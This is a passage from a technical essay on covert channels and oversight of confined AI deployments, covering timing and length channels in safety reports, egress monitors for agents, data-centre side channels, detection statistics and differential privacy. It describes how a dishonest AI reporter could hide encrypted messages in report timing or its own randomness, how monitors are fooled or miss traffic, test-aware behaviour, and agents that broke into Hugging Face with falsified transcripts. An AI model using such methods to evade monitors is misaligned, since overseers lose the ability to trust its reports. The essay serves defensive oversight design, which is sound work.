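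On Secure Xenix, a hardened version of the Unix operating system, Millen's method gave 47.6 bits per second for a channel through a shared table of files and 0.5 for one through directories. The guide also advises analysts to add the rates of channels a sender can use at the same time, although the official criteria did not require this.

### How slow is slow enough

The US Defense Department's 1985 standard for secure computers includes *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. The guideline treated rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It accepted rates below 1 bit per second in most settings because eliminating such slow channels could be very expensive. It also required systems to be able, wherever possible, to audit the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. Over a day, these three rates come to 8.6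 million, 86,400 and 8,640 bits.

The 1993 guide says that no specific policy justifies the two lower limits and that the right limit depends on the data. In one example, a system holds 10,000 satellite images of crops. A channel of 10,000 bits per second could leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and auditors would probably notice a channel in use for that long. According to the guide, that rate is tolerable. In the other example, the system produces 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak a key in less than 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

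In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) objected to relying on capacity when the message is short. They describe a noiseless channel that takes 1 tick to send its first bit, 2 ticks for the second, 4 for the third, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2^n − 1 ticks, so the long-run rate, and therefore the capacity, is zero. Yet the channel delivers four bits in 15 ticks. A channel that delivers 100 bits in its first tick and pure noise afterwards also has zero capacity.

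A proposed "small message criterion" would supplement capacity by specifying how many bits may leak, in how much time, and with what accuracy. In the running example, a host might decide that no one may learn 14 bits (nearly enough to name a user) within a month with better than 1% accuracy. This is much stricter than a limit of 1 bit per second, which would allow that leak in 14 seconds.

### What the choice of second can carry

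In the running example, the deployment sends one report a minute. Suppose the host has checked that the content of every report is honest but lets the reporter choose which second of the minute to send it. Those 60 choices allow timing alone to carry log₂ 60, or about 5.9, bits per report. With 1,440 reports a day, that is about 8,500 bits a day.

The hidden signal can carry 0.098 bits per second, just under the rate above which the Defense Department wanted channels audited. Leaking the model's weights at this rate would take about 2.6 million years. But three reports can carry enough information to identify one of the 20,000 users, and a 256-bit key would take 44 minutes to leak.

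The figure assumes that an accomplice can tell one second from the next. If network delays blur the arrival times and the accomplice can distinguish only six moments in each minute, a report still carries 2.6 bits. If the accomplice can measure milliseconds, it carries 15.9 bits. Halving the precision removes only one bit per report, so blurring the times is a weak defence compared with removing the choice of when to send.

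The host can prevent the reporter from signaling through the exact time a report is sent by running its own small program that holds each report until the next full minute. The same program can make all reports the same length and their content less precise. Suppose each report contains a count of flagged conversations from 0 to 999, followed by 0 to 999 bytes of blank padding, with the amount chosen by the reporter. The table shows what each restriction removes.

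| Feature | Bits per report if free | Restriction | Bits left | Cost to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of sending | 5.9 | Always on the minute | 0 | An alarm waits half a minute on average |
| Length | 10.0 | Always the same | 0 | A long incident needs several reports |
| Count | 10.0 | Four bands: 0, 1–9, 10–99, 100 or more | 2 | 10 flagged conversations look the same as 99 |
| Total per day | 37,200 | | 2,880 | |

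The choices are independent, so the total capacity is the sum of their bits. An outsider who sees only the encrypted traffic can use the first two features, while the overseer can use all three.

Coarse bands give the overseer all the information it needs if their edges match the thresholds for its decisions. An overseer that investigates only when the count reaches 10 needs just two bands, so each report can carry at most one bit. Reporting less often reduces the channel's capacity much more. One four-band report an hour can carry at most 48 bits a day, but the overseer may learn of an attack an hour late.

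These estimates assume that a report goes out every minute whatever happens. If the reporter may skip one, the gap can carry up to one bit, so the overseer should treat a missing report as an alarm.

Adding noise instead of removing choices can slow legitimate traffic. Moskowitz and Kang consider a database in which an update goes through only if every party with a copy agrees. One party can signal to the user who requests the update by agreeing or refusing, which carries one bit per attempt. The system can add noise by making parties refuse at random. With 15 parties who each refuse 10% of the time, their formulas give a capacity of about 0.15 bits per attempt, but an honest update then needs almost five attempts on average instead of one. Random false alarms in a safety report would similarly make the alarm harder to use as a code, but also harder to believe.

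Moskowitz and Kang doubt that high-assurance systems can eliminate covert channels, because reliable systems need acknowledgements. An overseer that sends new detection rules into a confined deployment will want to know that they arrived, and the timing of the acknowledgement can carry a message out. Their pump stores each incoming message in a buffer and acknowledges it after a random delay based on how quickly the recipient has been answering lately. They report that this makes even a very short covert message hard to send quickly, without slowing the system down when both sides work at about the same speed.

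### Hiding a signal in noise

A host could also leave the sender some freedom and watch for misuse. To avoid detection, the sender then has to keep its signal faint enough to pass for noise. Under the square-root law, which holds for many channels, the sender can reliably get only about L√n bits through undetected in n uses of the channel, where L is a constant that depends on the channel. If it tries to send more, either the host detects it or the receiver cannot decode the message. *Covert Optical Communication* (2014) proves this for light signals under mild conditions.

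Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, worked out the constant for a sender that adds a weak signal of power P to random background noise. Let N_w be the power of the noise at the watcher's detector and N_r its power at the receiver. The derivation has three steps:

- Each use gives the watcher evidence of about ¼(P/N_w)², measured as the relative entropy between signal and no signal. Keeping the total over n uses below a limit δ requires P to be at most about 2N_w√(δ/n).
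- Each use gives the receiver about P/(2N_r ln 2) bits.
- Multiplying by n gives a total of (N_w/N_r) · √(δn) / ln 2 bits.

The square root appears because halving the signal's power halves the information it carries but cuts the evidence of it to a quarter. The sender therefore does best by spreading a very faint signal over many uses of the channel.

If both noise levels are equal and δ is 0.01, the watcher's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most about 7 percentage points. The formula then allows about 5.5 bits in a day of reports (1,440 uses) and about 105 bits in a year. These numbers are rough because the law describes very large n, and *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) warns against applying it to a finite number of uses. The rate per use shrinks towards zero, so the channel's Shannon capacity is zero, but 105 bits would be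 enough to name seven users, which is the kind of leak Moskowitz and Kang had in mind.

In *Experimental Validation of Provably Covert Communication Using Software-Defined Radio*, Bali, Bailey and colleagues (2025) tested the law with radios on a wired, shielded network with artificial noise, and reported that the measurements agreed with the theory. The watcher knew the design of the equipment and the exact timing. Its only disadvantages were that it could not control the noise and did not know a secret that the sender and receiver had shared beforehand.

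The law also requires the noise to be independent from one channel use to the next, and the watcher to know its exact strength. If the sender can secretly choose when to transmit, it can send somewhat more. If the watcher is unsure how strong the noise is, the number of hidden bits may grow in proportion to n. *Fundamental Limits of Covert Communication over Classical-Quantum Channels* (2016) lists conditions under which a sender can hide nothing, a fixed number of bits, a number that grows with the logarithm of n, or a constant rate. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) describes timing channels through queues that can sustain a constant rate if the two parties share a long enough secret key.

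For an AI system that writes reports, the weakest assumption is that the sender does not control the noise. Suppose an honest reporter picks the second at which it sends each report at random. A dishonest reporter can pick it according to an encrypted message instead. As with the odd or even cents on Lampson's bill, the statistics do not change, so the reporter can use all 8,500 bits a day without risk of detection. The same problem arises with a language model that chooses its words partly at random. The square-root law can protect a host when the randomness comes from the network or the hardware, but not when it comes from the reporter.

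### A bit ledger for AI agents

Alfredo Metere of the company Enclawed has built a monitor for the outgoing messages of AI agents that tries to destroy hidden signals rather than recognise them. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* describes ten stages that all outgoing text passes through. Some rewrite the text into a standard form, others estimate how much hidden data it might contain, and the last ones control when it leaves. The design assumes that an attacker controls the agent but not the computer that runs the monitor, so it suits a host that distrusts its own AI system but would not protect an overseer who distrusts the host.

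The monitor keeps a separate ledger for each destination, which works like a bucket of tokens that refills at a fixed rate. Each token is worth one hidden bit. The monitor estimates the most bits a message could be hiding and removes that many tokens. Once the bucket is empty, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. If a bucket holds b bits and gains r bits per second, at most b + rT bits can pass in T seconds. With 100 bits to start with and one more every 100 seconds, at most 964 bits can pass in the first day.

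This limit is only as reliable as the estimates. Metere deliberately sets them high, so a 50-character block of encoded data counts as 300 bits, and harmless attachments can use up the budget too. But a hidden code that the scanner classifies as ordinary prose could be counted as too few bits. Each destination also has its own budget, so an accomplice who can watch ten destinations can receive ten times as much. A confined deployment with a single oversight channel avoids this second problem.

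Metere wrote 15 programs that hide random bits in text, images, sound or timing, each with a matching decoder. The programs measure residual capacity, which is the mutual information between the hidden and decoded bits. A finite sample shows a little mutual information by chance even when the channel leaks nothing, so Metere subtracts a standard correction and treats negative results as zero. For yes-or-no bits, the correction is 1/(2N ln 2), where N is the number of test bits. With 1,000 test bits, this is about 0.0007 bits, roughly the leak when a decoder is right 51.6% of the time, so a test of that size could miss a real leak that small.

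The text tests used 20 trials for each hiding method and setting. With every stage active, the measured residual capacity was zero for all the methods tested. With the default settings, the monitor removed 60.2% of the capacity on average. Of the nine methods that hide data in the text itself and have listed results, the default settings removed all the capacity from five and none from the other four, although the monitor flagged every attempt. Metere leaves the stricter stages in a logging mode at first because they can damage or block legitimate messages.

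The timing results are consistent with the arithmetic for the running example. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel open. Releasing messages at a fixed pace closed it but caused delays that users would notice. An agent can still choose not to send anything, and Metere accepts that one bit can always leak this way. The monitor can fill the gaps with dummy messages, but this option is off by default.

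The design also limits one feature of images that can carry a signal. Fixing this feature at a single value would ruin the picture, so the monitor rounds it to one of eight levels, which leaves at most 3 bits per image. Images and sound with a valid digital signature from an approved program skip these defences, so their safety depends on that program.

An optional stage has a language model rephrase every message. This should remove hidden codes that fixed rules would miss, but Metere did not include it in the measurements. It may also hinder an overseer more than any other stage, because the overseer would lose the AI system's exact words as evidence.

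The zeros apply only to the 15 programs. A report with four permitted values and a fixed sending time doesn't need such a test, so the monitor is more useful for free text, where counting the possible messages doesn't help.

### Signals out of a sealed data centre

Software can restrict only the links it controls, and a data centre's owner may have hidden transmitters in the hardware. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, considers this case. In its scenario, inspectors working under a future international agreement would tap the centre's fibre links to check what its AI chips are doing. The taps are useful only if little or no data can bypass them, for example through radio waves, sound, power cables or cooling water.

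MIRI does not try to block everything. It aims to hold hidden traffic to a few thousand bits per second by combining metal enclosures, filters, jamming, sensors and inspections. The calculation uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the capacity of a channel with a frequency band of width B, signal power S and noise power N:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Solving for the signal-to-noise ratio gives S/N = 2^(C/B) − 1. To keep the capacity C to 1% of the bandwidth B, the signal's power must be at most 0.007 times the noise, or −22 decibels (each drop of 10 decibels cuts the power to a tenth). To keep a 1-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits per second, C/B must be one millionth, so the signal can be at most about 1/1,400,000 of the noise, or −62 decibels.

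These two figures follow from the theorem, but whether a real data centre can achieve them depends on how strong a hidden transmitter can be without inspectors or sensors finding it, how much the enclosure weakens the signal, and how strong the jamming is. Nobody has measured these together in a working data centre. MIRI cites tests in which existing enclosures weakened radio signals by 100 decibels, but it expects that level to be hard to match in an enclosure with openings for air, power and fibre. The other rates in the proposal also come from a mixture of sources:

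| Route | Bits per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips, through 15 cm of concrete | 100,000 | Measurement |
| Sound through 63.5 mm of steel | 17 million | Measurement with special equipment |
| Power cable, using software alone | 1,000 | Measurement |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of thousands | MIRI's calculation |
| 64 power cables with filters but no jamming | 640,000 to 4.3 million | MIRI's calculation from assumed signal strengths |
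| One power cable with filter and jamming | Tens | MIRI's expectation |
| Total that the design tolerates | A few thousand | MIRI's choice |

MIRI's cooling-water estimate is 1.5 million bits per second before it rounds down to be cautious, but its stated inputs give about 1.1 million. This small error matters less than the power cables. If each of the 64 cables still carried 50 bits per second after jamming, together they would leak 3,200 bits per second, which could use up most of the allowance.

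To show that such a rate is tolerable, MIRI considers a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, or 560 billion bits. At 5,000 bits per second, moving it takes 112 million seconds, about three and a half years. The size of the model and the rate are both assumptions, and so is the idea that a thief needs every bit. If the 16- to 100-fold compression that Brown and colleagues estimate also worked on this model, the theft would take between 81 and 13 days. (Caps on a facility's legitimate links depend on the same kind of arithmetic.)

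The tolerated rate of 5,000 bits per second is 50 times what the Defense Department called high in 1985. MIRI can accept it because the inspectors are looking for secret training runs and undeclared models, which need to move a lot of data. A host that wants to protect its users could not accept it, because in the running example the channel could leak 54 megabytes a day, or 540 bytes about each of the 100,000 conversations.

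Sensors could reduce the rate further, because a transmitter has to stay hidden from them. The inspectors generate the jamming noise, so their sensors can subtract it, but an accomplice outside cannot. MIRI cites a demonstration in ordinary radios that removed 39 decibels of such noise, leaving about 1/7,900 of it. In the formula from Ahmadi and colleagues, this lowers N_w but not N_r. Over one day on a 1-gigahertz band, with δ at 0.01 and jamming as the main source of noise, the formula gives a limit of 1.9 million hidden bits without the subtraction and about 240 with it. A steady 1,000 bits per second would total 86 million bits over the same day. But the result requires the inspectors to know the exact strength of the remaining noise, which is unlikely among machines whose activity changes all the time.

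MIRI estimates that the parts would cost 0.1% to 0.5% as much as the racks they protect, not counting guards and inspections. The proposal is based on three weeks of research without a prototype, and MIRI expects that governments would want to build one and attack it before relying on the design. The proposal also assumes that the owner wants to avoid getting caught and needs the hidden channel for a long time, but at 5,000 bits per second, a 256-bit key would leak in about a twentieth of a second.

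## How few bits detection needs in theory

A host can narrow an oversight channel to a few bits a day by fixing the timing and length of its reports and restricting their content. Whether an overseer can still detect misuse through such a channel is a problem in hypothesis testing, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing between two explanations of the same data, in this case that the day was normal or that it was abnormal. A single bit is sometimes as useful as the complete records and sometimes worthless, depending mostly on who holds the evidence when someone has to evaluate it.

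### A daily alarm

In the running example, suppose a classifier inside the deployment flags 0.1% of conversations on a normal day and 0.2% on an abnormal one. With 100,000 conversations a day, the expected number of flags is 100 on a normal day and 200 on an abnormal one. Chance typically moves these counts by about 10 and 14, respectively. A small program inside the deployment counts the flags and sends one bit, set to "alarm" if the count is 150 or more.

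If conversations are independent, the binomial distribution gives both error rates. The probability that the count reaches 150 on a normal day is about 0.0000019, or once in roughly 1,500 years. The probability that it stays below 150 on an abnormal day is about 0.0001, so the detection rate is about 99.99%.

The formula relies heavily on flags being independent. Suppose flags come in batches of ten, each set off by a single script or project. A normal day then has about 10 batches, and 15 trigger the alarm. The alarm would sound on 8% of normal days and miss 10% of abnormal ones. A host should therefore set the threshold from its own past counts rather than the formula.

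By Stein's lemma, no test with a capped false-positive rate can beat the 2^(−nD) rule that Liao and colleagues used for the chance of a miss after n observations. The relative entropy D between the normal distribution p and the abnormal one q is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

D is called the error exponent. For flag rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, it is 0.00044 bits per conversation, or 44 bits a day. The lemma applies to very long runs and allows a threshold just above the normal average. By setting the threshold at 150, the host gives up about 31 of the 44 bits in exchange for almost no false alarms.

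Compressing the observations can lower D but cannot raise it. Suppose the extra 100 flags come from 111 harmful conversations, of which the classifier detects 90%, and that normal days have no harmful conversations. A reader who recognised harm without error would get 160 bits of evidence a day from the full transcripts. The flags keep only 44 bits, so the classifier loses nearly three quarters of the evidence before any data is released. This is mainly because the flags mix the harmful conversations with 100 false positives.

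### Inside or outside

Reducing the day's flags to one bit does not weaken detection any further, because an overseer with the whole list would only count the flags and compare the total with 150. How much information has to leave therefore depends on how much of the work is done inside. The table assumes that a short transcript has 500 words, or about 3,000 characters of 8 bits each.

| Work done inside | What leaves | Most it can carry in a day |
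|---|---|---|
| Classifying, counting and deciding | One alarm bit | 1 bit |
| Classifying and counting | The number of flags | 17 bits |
| Classifying | A yes or no for every conversation | 100,000 bits |
| Nothing | Every transcript | 2.4 billion bits |

With the same classifier and threshold, all four arrangements produce the same alarm. The last arrangement also lets the overseer keep the detection rules secret from the host, replace them without asking, and go back to old conversations with a new question. Moving the classifier inside gives up most of that control and makes the alarm depend on a program the overseer can't watch.

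The arrangement that sends one bit per conversation has a theory of its own. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2022), in *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing*, consider n users who each see one observation and send one of M possible messages to a central server. (They call this number D.) The server has to tell p from q with two error rates that add up to at most 10%. Let n* be the number of observations it would need if it saw them in full. With M messages, the number it needs is at most

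c · n* · max{1, min(k, log n*) / M}

where k is the number of different values an observation can take and c is a constant. For one-bit messages, M is 2, so the cost is at most a factor of the order of log n*. They also prove that this is the best possible general result, by constructing pairs of distributions for which the logarithmic factor is unavoidable.

An older, much weaker guarantee came from a simple rule in which each user reports whether the observation is likelier under p or under q. It allowed the number of observations to grow as the square of n*. If the server needs 1,000 full observations, the older rule could require roughly a million, while the best one-bit rule requires a few thousand, ignoring the constant factor. That factor may be large, since the explicit one in the proof is 1,800, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the number of observations grows than for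 predicting it in a particular deployment.

When the classifier answers only yes or no, k is also 2, so one bit loses nothing. To tell a flag rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, the server needs about 16,000 conversations, or four hours of traffic. The logarithmic factor arises when the classifier produces a finely graded score and the host cuts it to one bit. The factor disappears if the host allows a few more bits. When n* is one million, its natural logarithm is about 14, so a 4-bit score with 16 bands is enough.

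The best one-bit rule can also be fragile. Pensia and colleagues construct a case in which a common behaviour is slightly more or less frequent under one hypothesis than the other, and a very rare sign occurs under only one of them. The most efficient single bit reports only the rare sign. If the real distribution drifts just enough for the sign to vanish, the bits look the same under both hypotheses, although the shift in common behaviour is still detectable. In a deployment, the rare sign might be a phrase that one group of attackers uses until it learns to avoid it. A rule designed to withstand drift also needs at most a logarithmic factor more samples than the best drift-resistant test on full data, so a host has good reason to prefer one.

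Identifying the kind of misuse can take far more observations than detecting whether there is any. When observations are available in full, the number needed to tell N possible explanations apart grows with log N. When each observation is compressed into a short message, the number must in some cases grow with N itself, even if each user can adapt its message to those sent before. This is because each user in the model sees only one observation before compressing it. A program inside the deployment has access to all the observations and can use 10 bits to report which of 1,000 kinds of misuse is occurring.

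### When the overseer holds half the evidence

Sometimes detection requires combining a record from inside the deployment with one from outside it. Suppose an AI agent in the deployment uses network tools in about half of all minutes, and a company elsewhere logs attacks on its servers in about half of all minutes. Each record looks ordinary by itself, but if the agent is behind the attacks, the two records agree in 90% of minutes instead of 50%. The overseer has the attack log, but the agent's activity log is inside the deployment.

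Ahlswede and Csiszar (1986), in *Hypothesis testing with communication constraints*, introduced this class of problem. One party sees a sequence X and can send R bits per observation to another, who sees Y and has to decide between two joint distributions. They found an exact formula for one case, testing against independence, in which X and Y are related under the first hypothesis and unrelated under the second. With the chance of overlooking a real link held below a fixed level, the chance of reporting a link that doesn't exist shrinks with exponent

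E(R) = max I(U;Y) subject to I(U;X) ≤ R

where U is a blurred version of X. The sender blurs its record until R bits are enough to describe it, and chooses the blur that keeps as much information as possible about Y.

In the example, sending the whole activity log takes 1 bit per minute and gives an exponent of 0.53. At a tenth of a bit per minute, the best blur gives 0.063, only about a fifth more than the 0.053 from sending every tenth minute exactly as recorded. U cannot contain more information about Y than about X, so the exponent can never exceed R. This means that, in the long run, each bit sent can at most halve the chance of a mistaken link.

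Safety alarms more naturally fit the opposite arrangement, in which the records are unrelated in the normal case and misses are the error that has to shrink. Han (1987), in *Hypothesis testing with multiterminal data compression*, gave a lower bound on the exponent for general pairs of distributions. It is tighter than Ahlswede and Csiszar's bound, but equals theirs for testing against independence. Wu and Watanabe (2026), in *Distributed Hypothesis Testing Against Dependence*, proved that Han's bound is exact when the records are unrelated in the normal case, and disproved a simpler formula that Han had conjectured. Nobody has found a comparable formula for arbitrary pairs of distributions in the forty years since the problem was posed.

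There is a complete answer for very short messages. Bounhar, Sarkiss and Wigger (2026), in *Distributed Detection under Stringent Resource Constraints*, describe a one-bit strategy due to Han and Kobayashi. The sender checks whether its own record looks normal and sends the result, and the receiver declares the day normal only if its own record also looks normal. The exponent is

min D(π ‖ q)

where π ranges over all joint distributions whose two separate records look the same as under p. These are the cases that would pass both checks, and the exponent depends on the one that q produces most easily. Shalaby and Papamarcou proved that, for a large class of distributions, no strategy does better as long as the number of bits grows more slowly than the number of observations. If the receiver has no relevant data of its own, the formula reduces to Stein's exponent, which is why the daily alarm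 could do with one bit. But if q changes only the relation between the records, q itself passes both checks and the exponent is zero. A daily bit about the agent's activity would be useless to an overseer looking for attacks that match it.

A single bit is useless for detection, but 40 bits would be plenty. If the host sends one bit of its activity log for each of 40 randomly chosen minutes, and the overseer requires at least 33 matches with the attack log, the overseer detects 96% of real links. Unrelated records reach that threshold about twice in 100,000 tries.

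Even fewer bits need to leave the deployment if the overseer sends the attack log in, which is possible because confinement restricts only what goes out. A program inside can then compare the complete records and return one bit. The theory omits this option because it fixes who sends and who receives. The drawbacks are that the host may see what the overseer knows and that the overseer has to trust the program.

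Noise on the link can ruin a one-bit report. Bounhar and colleagues show that if the link can turn any signal into any other, a small number of transmissions gives the receiver no better exponent than its own data would. If 1% of alarms arrive as "normal", the overseer misses at least 1% of abnormal days no matter how much evidence there was inside, and noise added for privacy has the same effect. The receiver keeps the full exponent if there is at least one signal that the link can never turn an alarm into. A practical version is a digitally signed "all clear" that the overseer must receive every day to regard the day as normal. Errors on the link then cause false alarms instead of misses.

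### One user among 20,000

Five harmful conversations from one user would not be noticeable in the daily count, because they raise the expected number of flags from 100 to just under 105, less than half of the usual daily variation. Lowering the threshold far enough to detect them would set off the alarm on nearly half of all normal days.

A test that counts flags for each user separately works much better. If all 20,000 users hold five conversations a day, and a harmless conversation has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, the chance that a given harmless user gets three or more flags in a day is about one in 100 million. Across all users, that is about one false alarm every 14 years. The user with five harmful conversations gets at least three flags 99% of the time. The program still sends only one bit a day, which now indicates whether any user has reached three flags. But it has to run where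 it can tell users apart, and sending the overseer every flag with the user's name would reveal far more than the alarm.

Real users are less uniform than this. Suppose 20 of them write crime novels or study computer viruses, and the classifier wrongly flags a fifth of their conversations. On about 70% of days, at least one of those 20 would set off a false alarm. If a harmful user turns up once a month, the share of alarms that are genuine falls from 99% to about 5%. The program can keep a list of users whom a reviewer has cleared, but a harmful user on that list could escape detection.

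A patient user could also spread the five conversations over a month. If the program counts flags over 30 days and keeps the threshold at three, it wrongly picks out about ten users a month. A threshold of four reduces that to about one user every three months and still catches 92% of users with five harmful conversations. Longer memory inside the deployment can therefore replace bits on the link, but it requires keeping users' records for longer.

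### What follows an alarm

The overseer learns from an alarm that something has changed, but very little about what. The number of flags can double because misuse has increased, or because a news event has led thousands of harmless users to ask about explosives. The overseer has to look further to find out which, and most of what it finds will be harmless.

In the earlier case of 10 harmful conversations a day and a detection rate of 90%, now with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier flags 9 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones each day, so about 8% of flags are genuine. If the host released the transcript behind every flag, it would expose those 100 harmless conversations, and a reviewer spending five minutes on each transcript would need about nine hours to read a day's flags.

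A second classifier inside can improve these odds without sending anything. Suppose it is slower and more careful, and passes on 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. About 13 flags remain, of which 62% are genuine, and a reviewer can read them in an hour or so. The overall detection rate drops to 81%. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. Two versions of the same model may well misclassify the same conversation, in which case the second helps much less than calculated here.

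A related open problem in AISI's research agenda is how to strengthen a monitor's weak evidence that a model is hiding messages in its text, and how to filter out false positives. For ordinary misuse, the usual approach is to look at more data about fewer people.

The host can allow this by staged release, in which most reports are tiny and a few are large. Each step goes ahead only if the one before it has given a reason:

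| Step | What leaves | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Alarm or no alarm | 1 |
| After an alarm | Which of eight kinds of misuse | 3 |
| If the kind is serious | The name of a user | 14.3 |
| If the overseer still suspects that user | A short transcript | 24,000 |

Suppose an alarm occurs every 50 days and each one leads to the release of three names and three transcripts. The channel then carries about 1,440 bits a day on average, compared with 2.6 million if the host released every flagged transcript. Nearly all of the 1,440 bits come from the transcripts, with the alarms, categories and names together accounting for two bits a day.

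The average is a poor guide to the harm, though, because the harm falls entirely on the few people whose conversations are released, and they lose the protection completely. The average also doesn't constrain a dishonest reporter, which could raise an alarm every day and choose three transcripts for the information they contain. A host therefore also needs a hard limit on releases, such as three transcripts a month, with its consent required for any more. That limit holds the transcripts to 2,400 bits a day, even if every alarm is false.

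If the reporter decides on the next step, it controls what the overseer sees, but if the overseer decides, it can extract data through its questions, much as Smith's series of yes-or-no questions extracts a key. The host can also learn from each request what the overseer suspects. One reasonable compromise is to let the overseer choose flagged cases by number, without knowing whose they are, and to count every request against the monthly limit.

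Asking repeatedly does not in itself make a test more powerful. In *Distributed Sequential Hypothesis Testing With Zero-Rate Compression*, Salehkalaibar and Tan (2021) let the receiver answer each short message with one bit, either to request more or to end the exchange. When the average number of requests is limited, the best error exponent is the same as for a single fixed-length test. The case for staged release rests on how rarely the large reports are needed and how few people they concern.

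### What reviewers need, and what companies publish

AI companies already monitor their own agents in stages. At OpenAI, a model examines the company's coding agents' actions and reasoning after each session and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers (IT Brief UK, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, 2026). These companies can read everything, so their experience indicates how well staged monitoring works when leakage to the overseer is not a concern.

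*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how reviewers examine the activity a monitor has flagged, judge whether it is concerning, and decide on a response. To do this, they need the record of what the agent did, not just an alarm bit or a username, and they need it soon because offline monitoring takes place after the agent has acted. If a host releases only an alarm, someone inside will have to make these judgments.

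The published evidence does not establish how often all the stages together detect harmful activity. Anthropic and OpenAI, the only two companies GovAI found that had published anything on the subject, test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts written to contain harmful actions. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags these transcripts but not how many reach a human, and later filters can discard flagged ones. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every case that employees had flagged independently, which reveals little if employees notice only the obvious ones. In the arithmetic above, a system whose monitor detected 90% of cases detected 81% overall. If human reviewers also recognised 90% of what reached them, the overall figure would be 73%, but a report like Anthropic's would include only the monitor's 90%.

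GovAI recommends that companies publish the missing numbers: the share of outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay before detection. It adds that the synthetic attacks must resemble real ones for the shares to mean much. An overseer of a confined deployment needs the same numbers. They take up a few dozen bits a month and contain almost no information about any user, so they are among the best uses of the channel's capacity.

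Everything so far has assumed that the classifier inside is honest and up to date. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) collects evidence that this assumption can fail without anyone intending it. When METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring, it found that the system missed entire categories of traffic, including calls from one agent to another, and that simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors even when the monitors had a warning about the attack. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside its monitoring, yet the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the tests during which its agents broke into Hugging Face. In the running example, 0.1% of traffic is 100 conversations. If all ten harmful conversations were among them, the detection rate would be zero despite 99.9% coverage.

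A faulty record is as bad for monitoring as a missing one. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face incident was absent from the transcripts. METR also found falsifications, including commands and outputs that no longer matched what the agents had done, so even a perfect classifier would have judged the wrong events. Filter updates are another weak point. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has said it sometimes changes its filters without measuring how this affects the share of attacks they catch.

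A one-bit alarm makes such failures hard to see, because a day on which the classifier did not run looks the same as a day with nothing to report. The overseer can test for this by sending synthetic conversations and asking for the classifier's verdicts. Suppose it sends 20, each chosen by coin toss to be harmful or harmless, and requires 17 correct answers. A classifier with a 90% detection rate passes 98% of the time, while a program that guesses passes about once in 800 tries. The test uses 20 bits. It can expose a classifier that has stopped working. It can also expose one that misses newer kinds of misuse, since the overseer can base the harmful examples on them.

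Testing cannot expose a reporter that recognises the tests and behaves well only on them. It also doesn't help if the classifier works but the host changes the bit afterwards. If the host is dishonest, the overseer needs some way to check the inside computation, or occasional access to the records. Such access takes time and money even when the company cooperates. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, and their AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost roughly $400,000.

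## What a differential privacy budget lets an overseer see

An exact count can reveal one person's data to an observer who knows everyone else's, and a series of counts can do so even without that knowledge. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) describes an employer that pays for its staff's health care and regularly learns how many employees are having cancer treatment. If the number rises by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is having treatment. Similarly, an overseer who knows when a user joined could use a daily count of flagged conversations to guess whether that user's conversations were flagged.

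Differential privacy adds random noise to whatever leaves the deployment. A number, ε, limits how much the reports can still reveal about any one person. This works well for questions about the whole deployment, such as whether misuse has doubled, but badly for finding a single offender, because the noise hides what any one person did.

### Adding noise to a count

A reporting program M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible reports,

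P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The two sets may differ by the addition, removal or change of one record. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, that record can make a report at most 10.5% more likely, since e^0.1 is about 1.105. If ε is 1, it can make a report up to about 2.7 times as likely. The δ allows for rare outcomes in which the factor is larger, and a common choice is one in a million.

To meet this standard for a count, the host first works out the count's sensitivity, the most that one record can change it. The classifier either flags a conversation or doesn't, so the sensitivity of the number of flags is 1. The Laplace mechanism then adds a random amount z, positive or negative, with probability density

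(1/2b) · e^(−|z|/b), where b = sensitivity / ε

The scale b is also the average size of the noise. If one record moves the true count by 1, the exponent for any output changes by at most 1/b, which equals ε. The probability of that output therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

With ε at 0.1, the Laplace noise has a scale of 10. In the running example, the classifier flags about 100 conversations on a normal day and 200 on an abnormal one, and the alarm sounds at 150. The noise is not much larger than the chance variation already in these counts, so the alarm still catches about 99% of abnormal days. False alarms increase from one in 1,500 years to about two a year, because Laplace noise is occasionally large.

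### One conversation or one person

This noise protects a single conversation, which *A glossary of differential privacy terms* calls event-level privacy. Somebody with 20 flagged conversations in a day gets much less protection, because ε grows in proportion to the number of records and reaches 2 for all 20 together. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives the US government's advice on such choices. According to Captain Compliance's summary, *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, it recommends user-level privacy as the safest default because event-level privacy can fail to protect people who appear in the data often.

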